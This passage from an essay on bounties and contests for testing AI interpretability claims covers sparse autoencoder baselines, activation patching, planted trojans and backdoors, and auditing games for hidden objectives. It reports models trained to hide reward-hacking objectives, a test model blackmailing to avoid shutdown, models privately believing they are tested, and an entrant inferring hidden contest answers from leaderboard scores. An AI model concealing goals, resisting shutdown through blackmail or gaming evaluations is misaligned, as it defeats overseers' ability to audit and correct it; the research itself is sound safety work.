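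The rules should also give the standard of proof as a number. For a claimed failure rate of at most 1%, the judge might require a result on 1,000 fresh requests that would occur less than 1% of the time if the claim were true, which means at least 19 failures. A model that really failed 2% of the time would reach 19 only about 62% of the time, so a finder with a correct report would still lose fairly often. The rules could let the judge test more requests when the count falls just short, but they would have to say so in advance. Otherwise, a biased judge could keep testing until the result suited the sponsor.

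### Appeals

Many contests allow no appeal. The *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made the sponsor's decisions "final and binding on all matters". This is reasonable for an essay prize, where the judges are choosing between opinions, but it makes less sense when a finder says that the judge ran the wrong version of the model.

Bounty platforms act as a point of contact when finders and sponsors disagree (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). Clear standards make these disputes easier to settle. For example, a flaw that exposes someone else's data normally gets a lower severity score if an attacker must know an unpredictable ID number to exploit it. HackerOne's *Severity* guide allows a higher score if the finder demonstrates a reliable way to get these numbers, so a finder who disagrees with the first score knows what evidence would change it.

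Allowing appeals can save the sponsor money. Suppose half of the rejections in the $33,000 example were mistakes and appeals would correct them all. The finder's chance of acceptance would rise from 70% to 85%, and the necessary reward would fall to about $27,000. The $6,000 saved could pay for many hours of an appeal panel's time.

The appeals panel should not include anyone who made the first decision. The first decision should come with written reasons so that the finder can respond to them. A small fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage people from appealing automatically. Sponsors should be able to appeal too, since a judge may wrongly accept a report and damage confidence in a true claim.

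### Errors of detail and errors of conclusion

A judge may agree that an error is real but still have to decide how much it matters. Nature gives the example of a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which European governments used to support cuts in public spending. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment, found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted this and other errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound. Elson thinks the errors weakened that conclusion.

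If a bounty paid only for overturning a conclusion, Herndon's reward would have depended on who won that argument. Less depends on the outcome under ERROR's sliding bonus, which pays something for small errors and much more for errors that affect a core conclusion. But a large jump in pay between two severity levels gives both sides a reason to dispute borderline cases.

For numerical claims, a sponsor can avoid a sudden jump in the reward by paying according to the size of the error. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 1%, and the sponsor pays $5,000 for each doubling above that figure. A true rate of 2% earns $5,000 and 4% earns $10,000, with rates in between paid on the same logarithmic scale. If the judge saw 40 failures in 1,000 fresh requests, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 2.9%, and the sponsor would pay about $7,700 based on that cautious figure.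 A dispute over one or two answers would change the reward by only a few hundred dollars, so neither side would gain much by arguing.

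## What would refute an interpretability claim

Paying by the size of an error works only when a claim contains a number, and interpretability claims usually don't. A researcher who labels a feature "French" hasn't said how much French text the feature may miss, or what the model would do without it, so a judge would have nothing to measure a finder's report against.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this research into three steps: break the model into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. A bounty could pay outsiders to do the third step if the description is specific enough to fail a test.

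### Four ways for a label to be wrong

Labeling a feature "French" implies at least four things. The feature should be active on French text and inactive on other text. Altering it should change what the model does with French. The evidence for the label should also be better than a null baseline, which is what the same method produces when there is nothing to find.

Labels are usually chosen from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and those can't show which French texts a feature labeled "French" misses. One way to look for misses is to reword a passage and see whether the feature stays active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Rare features stayed active on 65% of paraphrases in a small autoencoder, and on 58.5% in one that was four times as wide and let more features be active at once.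 Common features stayed active on more than 95% in both.

The limit on how many features could be active at once had the largest effect. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128, the figure for rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the autoencoder became better at reconstructing the model's activations. Some features track particular words, so if a feature stops activating when the text is paraphrased, that is evidence only against a label that describes meaning.

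The standard automated test of labels is also poor at detecting misses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model writes a description of a feature, and a second copy of the model uses that description to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of the passages do, so random guessing scores 50%.

Suppose that 2% of all passages are French, and that a feature fires on only a tenth of those and on nothing else. In 10,000 passages, it fires on 20 French passages and misses 180. All 50 activating passages in the test would be French, but only about one of the other 50 would be. A reader who predicted that the feature fires on all French text would therefore score about 99%, although it misses nine French passages out of ten. A finder could expose this by checking the feature on a random sample of French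 text.

A feature can also fire for the wrong reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who tested a "fish" feature only on anglers' photographs would see it fire on nearly every fish and not learn that it was partly responding to fingers. Researchers call an explanation an interpretability illusion if it looks right on the data used to find it but fails on broader or deliberately altered data. A finder could test for this illusion with photographs of empty hands.

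Showing that a feature's label is wrong may not refute much else. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that the usual scoring mixes up the quality of the written explanation with how interpretable the feature is. If a "French" feature turns out to fire only on French recipes, the sponsor can change the label and keep the feature, so the finding deserves a small reward. A finder who shows that no simple label fits has found a more serious flaw.

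### Features that fire without doing anything

A feature may fire on exactly the right texts and still have no influence on the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a Claude model that both fired on the word "green" and looked alike by the usual measures. Researchers asked the model what colour grass is and suppressed each feature in turn. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

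The second feature, however, mostly fed into later features concerned with computer colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue. A finder who had tried only the question about grass might have reported the feature as inert, so a causal claim needs to specify the behaviour it covers.

Anthropic also asked a Claude model to pick out the influential feature in each of ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. These texts are the usual basis for labelling features, yet the result was barely better than guessing. The score improved to 0.355 when the model also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it fed into, though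 ten groups is a small sample.

This matters for safety because developers want to watch features linked to bad behaviour. Anthropic tested several "desperation" features in a scenario where a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one made the model commit blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. A monitor that watched one of the others might be watching a feature that is active when the model merely discusses desperation.

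### Activation patching

Researchers test the parts of a circuit with activation patching. They copy a component's activation, which is the set of numbers it produces on a particular input, from one run of the model into another.

GPT-2's circuit for names is a convenient example. In the clean prompt, John gives the drink and the answer is "Mary". In a corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one from the clean run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching component k as

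Δ(k) = F(Mₖ(x)) − F(M(x)).

Here x is the corrupted prompt, M is the model, Mₖ is the model with component k patched, and F measures how strongly the output favours the clean answer. F might be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If this difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1 after patching, then Δ(k) = 2, and patching this component alone restores a third of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts.

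The choice of F can reverse the result. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between raw scores and probabilities may change which components look important. The table shows how this can happen, using invented scores for a hypothetical model with only three possible answers.

| Run | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Score for "them" | "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
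| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 3.5% |
| Component A patched | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Component B patched | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 21.2% |

Component A matters more if importance is measured by the difference in scores between "Mary" and "John", because patching A adds 3 to that difference and patching B adds 2. But B matters far more if importance is measured by the probability of "Mary". Patching A suppresses "John" but leaves "them" well ahead, so the probability of "Mary" hardly changes. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that A is "the most important component" is true or false depending on which measure its author meant.

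The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Suppose a component detects that a name is repeated but not which name. If the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink, a name is still repeated, so the component behaves as before and patching it does nothing. If Charlie gives the drink, no name is repeated, and patching the same component could have a large effect. Lan and colleagues add that some kinds of corruption push a model into states it wouldn't normally enter, which can make an irrelevant component look important.

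Even a large Δ(k) for every component doesn't show that a proposed circuit is right, since some of its parts may be unnecessary. A further condition, called minimality, requires that for every component k in the circuit C,

D(M, C without k) > D(M, C),

where D measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's. In words, removing any part must make the match worse. A finder can refute a claim of minimality by naming one part that makes no difference, and checking all the parts of a 20-part circuit takes only 20 removals.

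The minimality condition needs two thresholds to be useful in a bounty. A circuit would satisfy it even if removing a part made the match only trivially worse, so the claim needs a minimum for how much worse the match must get. A minimal circuit can also be a bad match, so the claim needs an upper limit on D(M, C) too. If the thresholds, metric and prompts are fixed in advance, a judge could settle most reports by running a script.

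### Random baselines

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activation x as a weighted sum,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is one feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers, and each z is how active that feature is. The encoder computes the z values, and the decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that training makes the directions match the features the model itself uses.

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct their input well have also found the right features. They ran four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data, which would normally pass as fairly good, yet one of those three had found only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. With a more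 realistic mix of common and rare features, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well using largely the wrong features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested trained autoencoders on real models by comparing them with three null baselines. The frozen decoder has random directions that stay fixed during training. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can move them slightly. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which texts activate which feature are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The table gives average results for one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

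| Version | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a property such as a text's language or a person's profession, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for what language Parisians speak should still be French.

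Korznikov and colleagues report that partly random baseline autoencoders scored about as well as trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on the automated label test, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. If the baselines score this well, high scores on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

The summary favors the baselines because it uses the best one for each test. The frozen decoder nearly ties the trained autoencoders on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In 30 comparisons across different layers, models and designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reproducing the activations in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. On a later layer of Gemma, one trained design scored 0.81 on probing and its best baseline scored 0.74. Editing scores on that layer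 ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, so they barely distinguished the methods.

The baselines are only partly random. Both versions with a frozen decoder still have a trained encoder, which learns when each feature should fire, and the label test checks only when features fire. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore a better null baseline for that test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

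The soft-frozen decoder, which ties on editing, can still learn a good deal. Each of its directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can stay within this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature that was unrelated to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction has almost no chance of matching a true feature exactly under this limit, but a partial match may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, though that limit still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to such a feature.

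The study by Korznikov and colleagues refutes the common inference that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found real features if it scores well on these tests. It doesn't refute the claim that a particular feature makes Claude answer "Green", because that claim rests on suppressing the feature and watching the answer change. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A bounty could pay for this kind of work, since training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on a single chip.

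*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers replied that the result was valid but partly due to the automated labelling method. The commenter added that autoencoders may learn features of the text rather than of the model. If so, a feature could fire on French text even though the model does not use it to represent French.

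Defenders of sparse autoencoders have also disputed criticism of their use for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its features. The AxBench study found that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. The Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* points to a reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. The steering dispute has little bearing on the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, because a tool can be useful without matching a model's own features.

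### How noisy the benchmarks are

A null baseline helps only if the test can tell good autoencoders from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two tests that remove features and measure the effect on a simple classifier failed badly. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained, so they would rank an untrained autoencoder above a finished one.

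The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as which features the test samples. If the scores have standard deviation s, two single runs must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. For the automated label test this comes to 0.016, and for probing with a single feature it is 0.035. The 0.03 gap in probing that Korznikov and colleagues report would therefore mean little in single runs. They averaged three, and that gap was still not statistically significant.

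Training adds more randomness. Chanin trained four slight variants of one autoencoder design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures found differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder reproduced its input. On several popular tests, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

A new autoencoder's published lead of 0.02 may therefore not be a real improvement, and a finder who repeats the test and sees the lead vanish may not have refuted the claim. A bounty on such a claim would have to specify the number of training runs and the smallest difference that counts. Chanin's most reliable test, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, would be a sensible choice for the judge to use.

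### Two accounts of one network

Better tests won't settle every dispute. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both studied small networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as ways of reordering five objects. The first team concluded that the network turned each reordering into a matrix and multiplied the matrices. The second concluded that it sorted the reorderings into overlapping sets and tracked which sets they belonged to. Both papers passed peer review, but their results were hard to compare because the teams used different experimental methods. Wu and colleagues (2025) later brought the two accounts into one framework and, according to Lan and colleagues, found each partly right.

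If a bounty had been open on the first account, a judge in 2024 could have paid the second team for a refutation that was itself half wrong, or rejected a report that had found a real gap. Waiting a year for a third team would have been the best decision, but few finders would accept those terms. The judge could have done better with a narrower claim, such as "Removing the matrix calculation reduces accuracy to chance," because whether that is true doesn't depend on which overall account is right.

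Sometimes even a third team cannot determine which explanation is right, because several fit all the evidence equally well. Researchers call such explanations non-identifiable. Suppose two components of GPT-2 each copy the name "Mary" into the answer, and either is enough alone. A circuit containing just one of them matches the model's behaviour and is minimal, whichever one it contains. A circuit containing both is the most complete description, but it fails the minimality condition because removing either component leaves the answer unchanged.

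Lan and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that quite different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. They also cite a theoretical result by Sutter and colleagues, which suggests that some standard ways of matching an explanation to a network are too permissive to be informative. If researchers may pair parts of the network with parts of the explanation in any way, they can make almost any explanation fit. Korznikov and colleagues note a similar problem in the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders, since many sets of directions can rebuild the same data.

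The judge's decision depends on how the sponsor words the claim. If a finder shows that a second circuit is also enough to produce some behaviour, this does not refute a claim that the first circuit is enough. It does refute a claim that the model produces the behaviour only through the first circuit, and in that case the finder deserves the full reward. If the sponsor claims that the first circuit is how the model "really" produces the behaviour, the judge may have no right answer to find.

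### Reviewing without rewards

Lan and colleagues propose dealing with disputes like these through a public platform where researchers can post criticism, failed replications and partial results about a published paper at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, and some disappears when a server closes. Most of the group work at Martian, the company offering the $1 million interpretability prize, but their proposal doesn't involve paying finders.

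Over time, researchers would also use the platform to turn practices that repeatedly proved useful into shared guidelines, such as running every method on a null baseline or trying several kinds of corrupted prompt. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence. If somebody showed that a benchmark was unreliable, as Chanin did with two tests in SAEBench, readers could find every published claim that relied on it.

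This would suit contested explanations better than a bounty does, because a contributor could post a result that only complicates an explanation, and nobody would have to rule on whether the result refuted it. Wu and colleagues could have posted their reconciliation of two earlier papers, whereas a bounty for refuting either one might have paid them nothing.

The platform's weakness is that volunteers have little motivation to take part, because checking someone else's code is dull and earns little credit. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be much less useful without active participation. Volunteers will probably concentrate on famous or annoying papers and overlook many safety-relevant claims made elsewhere, such as a paragraph about internal monitoring in a long system card. A sponsor could combine the platform with bounties, using its guidelines to judge reports and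 its record of dependencies to set higher rewards for claims that support many others. Lan and colleagues caution that nobody should trust the guidelines until researchers have tested them in practice, or treat them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

### What Anthropic now claims for its tools

The claims worth testing have changed as developers have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely towards solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

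Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly, and it already runs some in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

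Some of these tools translate activations into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one made of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate rebuild. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

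A sentence such as "the model believes this is a test" is far easier to read than a list of feature labels, and easier to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. In principle, training could lead the two models to use "test" as a code for something else, and the rebuild would be just as accurate. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

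A finder could check such a description much as they would check a feature label. If the tool reports that a model believes it is being tested, removing clues that suggest a test should make the report disappear, and weakening the corresponding activation should make the model behave as it does when nothing suggests a test. Outsiders can try this on open models because Anthropic has released the tool's training code and several trained versions, but they can't try it on Claude without access to its activations.

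Lindsey's statement about production monitors would be almost impossible to refute because it commits Anthropic to so little. Anthropic would be wrong to promise more than it can deliver, but a sponsor that wanted outside scrutiny would have to publish something like a detection rate. It could claim, for example, that a monitor catches at least 80% of a defined kind of misbehaviour and raises false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary conversations.

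### Claims that suit a bounty

| Claim | Suitable for a bounty? | What a finder would submit |
|---|---|---|
| A feature fires on at least 90% of French passages and at most 1% of others | Yes | Error rates on fresh random samples of both |
| Suppressing a component cuts correct answers on a stated task by at least half | Yes, if finders can alter the model | A script that suppresses it and counts the answers |
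| A circuit reproduces a behaviour, and every part is necessary | Yes, if the sponsor fixes the metric, prompts and thresholds | A part that makes no difference, or prompts of the stated kind on which the circuit fails |
| A method beats a null baseline by a stated margin | Yes, if the sponsor fixes the number of runs | Baselines trained several times that close the gap |
| This circuit is the only one that produces the behaviour | Yes, though few researchers would claim it | A different circuit that works as well |
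| This is how the model really does it | No | Nothing that a judge could score |

People care most about the last kind of claim, and sponsors needn't abandon it entirely. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs. A sponsor could ask researchers to write their explanation as a program that predicts the model's answers, and pay finders for inputs on which the prediction fails more often than the researchers said it would. Someone who claimed to explain how GPT-2 handles names would have to decide whether the program covers only the fixed template or ordinary prose as well, and readers could see their choice.

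A program could predict well for the wrong reasons, so the sponsor should also test whether it predicts what happens when someone suppresses or patches parts of the model. Two different explanations might still pass every test. The sponsor could then say only that nobody had found a test that distinguished them, unless the organisers had built the mechanism into the model and already knew the answer.

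## Contests in which the answer is planted

Judging is much easier when the organisers already know the answer. In these contests, they choose a fact, train it into a model, keep a private record of it and pay whoever recovers it. For example, they might train an image classifier to label any picture that contains a spoon as a lawn mower. The judge then only has to check whether a finder submitted "spoon", rather than weigh up evidence as in an ordinary bounty. The organisers also learn which planted facts nobody found.

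### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small networks and asked people to work out the rules he had used to label the networks' training data. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that interpretability researchers often chose models and tasks that suited their methods. He wanted solvers to work on problems they had not picked themselves.

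The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper had labelled each image 1 if its distance from one reference image was small or large, and 0 if it was in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had developed "detectors" and "anti-detectors" for the reference image and output 1 when either kind responded. They supported this in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023) with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the output changes.

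Casper later regretted giving a hint that showed the reference image, because it let someone else find the rule by playing with the model, without any interpretability work. A judge can check a submission against the planted answer, but still has to ask how the finder reached it.

The second network took two numbers from 0 to 112 and put each pair into one of two categories. Casper's rule combined several inequalities with a remainder calculation. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not find the rule. They argued that nobody could reasonably recover it because the network had never learned it, and that the network mostly labelled each pair by interpolating from nearby ones.

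Casper could have rejected this, since he had asked for the rule. He accepted it "with some reservations" because he thought the explanation was thorough and left little room for improvement. At the winners' request, he and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave a total of $1,500 to the charity AI Safety Support.

A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, disputes the accepted answer. Its author arranges the pairs in a grid and argues that the network learns roughly where the label switches in each row. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match the network's output on 98.7% of pairs. The author did not validate this account independently and says it may be wrong.

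Casper couldn't settle this dispute from his private record. He had planted the rule, but the network had developed the mechanism during training, and he knew no more about that mechanism than the entrants did. Organisers can avoid this problem by building in the mechanism too. Casper mentions Tracr, a tool that constructs networks to carry out a known algorithm, but such networks may have little in common with ones that learn from data.

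### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

Casper's next contest ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and used a larger network that classified photographs. The organisers had given it 16 trojans, hidden weaknesses that make a network misclassify an image when a certain trigger appears. They published 12 of the triggers and kept four secret. For each secret trigger, they told entrants which wrong answer it produced and that it was an ordinary object in the picture.

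According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each secret trojan had a $1,000 reward, split among everyone who identified it, and entrants had one guess at each. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The table shows the guesses reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) and each entry's share of the money, calculated from the rules.

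| Entry | Found | Wrong guesses | Share of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 of 4 | None | $1,117 |
| Nicolson | 4 of 4 | None | $1,117 |
| Moore and colleagues | 3 of 4 | Basket (for carrot) | $783 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 | Christmas tree (for potted plant) | $783 |
| Nguyen | 1 of 4 | Barrel (for carrot), white dog (for chair), boxing gloves (for potted plant) | $200 |

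Five of the 20 guesses were wrong, so the entries missed a quarter of the planted triggers. The judges still needed some discretion, and accepted "wooden spoon" for spoon and "flowerpot" for potted plant. "Boxing gloves" was plainly not the planted trigger, which was a potted plant that made the network classify images as punching bags. But a network trained on photographs could easily have learned by itself to associate boxing gloves with punching bags. If so, Nguyen's method had found a real association, though the contest was right not to pay for it because it wasn't planted.

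A separate $4,000 prize went to the method that best helped ordinary people recognise the 12 published triggers. For each trigger, 100 people saw a method's pictures or captions and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best earlier method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Yun and colleagues beat that result. Several methods now worked for objects and for small patches pasted onto an image, but triggers that changed an image's whole style, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin, remained hard to identify. A sponsor would struggle to learn this from an ordinary bounty, because nobody knows how many flaws of each kind the finders have missed.

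### Hidden objectives in language models

Marks and colleagues (2025) applied the design to language models in an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective that was a form of reward hacking (seeking high scores in training instead of doing what its developers want). Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

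With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Organisers also can't rerun the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent that keeps no memory between attempts. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten predictions and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

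The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many fragments of text for the target model to continue. Tools that looked inside the model were less effective than this. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. On one type of model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16 attempts, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

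Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to teach the models not to confess. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest combination of training data and method, and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest combination.

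In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest to find hidden triggers in three very large language models, plus a smaller one as a warm-up. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model and nobody solved the other two, according to the organisers' results, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

The organisers did not fully control what they had planted. The warm-up model was supposed to recite the golden ratio in response to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when someone only mentioned pi. One entrant noticed that many prompts worked and spent a long time looking for a narrower trigger.

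tushard found that one large model wrote insecure password checks when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." The effect persisted across repeated runs and disappeared when the year was 2026. The phrase was not the planted trigger, so finding it didn't count as a solution, although a company using the model would want to know about it.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which opened in July 2026, the organisers measured the answers instead of planting them. Entrants receive a mathematics problem and a language model that solves it. They must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem were changed, for example by renaming the variables, adding an irrelevant detail or adding a premise that makes the problem impossible.

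For each kind of change φ, the organisers measure the model's accuracy on the original, a₀, and on the changed versions, a_φ. The label depends on the largest drop,

Δ = max (a₀ − a_φ).

The model's answer counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. Cases in between are excluded. A model that always solves the original but solves only 70% of the versions with an irrelevant detail has a Δ of at least 0.30, so its answer counts as spurious.

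Entrants are ranked by the share of hidden cases they classify correctly, with separate rankings for small models and models of any size. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that two simple methods scored about 58% and 69% on a sample, where guessing would give 50%. They offered entrants up to 10,000 hours on powerful chips but were still waiting for a sponsor to confirm a $500 award in each track. Entries are due on 25 October and the workshop is on 11 December, according to Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page.

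*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's results on the hidden cases used for the contest's leaderboards. The team classified 10 of 14 cases correctly in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time in either track. A method that ignored the problem and gave the same answer for every problem a particular model had solved classified 9 and 12 cases correctly, respectively.

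The team's method estimates from a model's activations how difficult a problem is, then predicts that answers to easier problems are robust. It doesn't identify the reasoning that makes an answer robust. On a different set of problems, answers to easier ones were instead less robust. Ishraq and colleagues think the contest's labels mostly record whether a model notices an added contradictory premise, though they base this estimate on only seven problems.

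Ishraq and colleagues also used the leaderboard to learn about the hidden answers and decide how many of each model's cases to call robust. Suppose an entrant first answers "spurious" everywhere, then changes the answer to "robust" for the five cases involving one model. If the score rises by one, three of those cases must be robust and two spurious. Ishraq and colleagues disclose this and warn that the final test may have a different balance of answers. Organisers could prevent it by hiding scores until the contest closes, but then entrants would get no feedback.

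### From planted facts to natural ones

A sponsor wants to know whether a method that finds planted facts would also find natural ones, meaning those a model learned in training without anyone intending it. The sponsor rarely cares about the planted facts themselves.

Planted contests are useful evidence because they can show that a method fails. The organisers can count every failure, whereas a researcher who presents a few striking features has chosen which successes to show. Judging is easy enough to repeat thousands of times, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and a second team can check the result on the same models. A method that misses most planted facts of some kind shouldn't be trusted to find natural facts of that kind unless there is a reason to think the natural ones are easier to find.

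Success is harder to interpret, partly because planting an answer leaves traces. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant in the Jane Street contest recognised the large models as altered versions of a public one, DeepSeek-V3. Subtracting the original weights showed what the organisers had changed. In some early layers, the changes pointed towards pieces of text containing "O" and full stops. Given these pieces, another AI model correctly suggested that the answer for the first model was the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules.

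This shortcut requires a clean copy of the model to compare against. In the image contest, the two methods that found all four secret triggers also compared the altered network with a clean one. When a fact wasn't planted, there may be no clean copy. A developer can compare its model before and after a stage of training, but that stage will have changed thousands of things at once. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit because narrow training alters a small and fairly readable part of a model.

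Some planted facts may be harder to find than natural ones. A planted flaw can depend on something as arbitrary as the first 15 digits of pi, which few natural flaws do, and a model that acquired a flaw by accident may not conceal it. In AuditBench, the difference between 51.3% and 22.2% came from changing only the training methods, with the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which of those methods, if any, most resembles the way a natural objective would arise, so neither figure can be used as an estimate for natural objectives.

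Entrants also know that there is something to find. In the image contest, they knew how many triggers to look for and what each one did. An auditor of an ordinary model lacks this information and may raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a method flags 80% of these but also 20% of the others. It would flag 40 models with a hidden objective and 190 without one, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct. A contest in which every model has a planted objective could measure the 80% detection rate but not the 20% false alarm rate. Organisers can fix this by including untouched models and deducting money for false reports.

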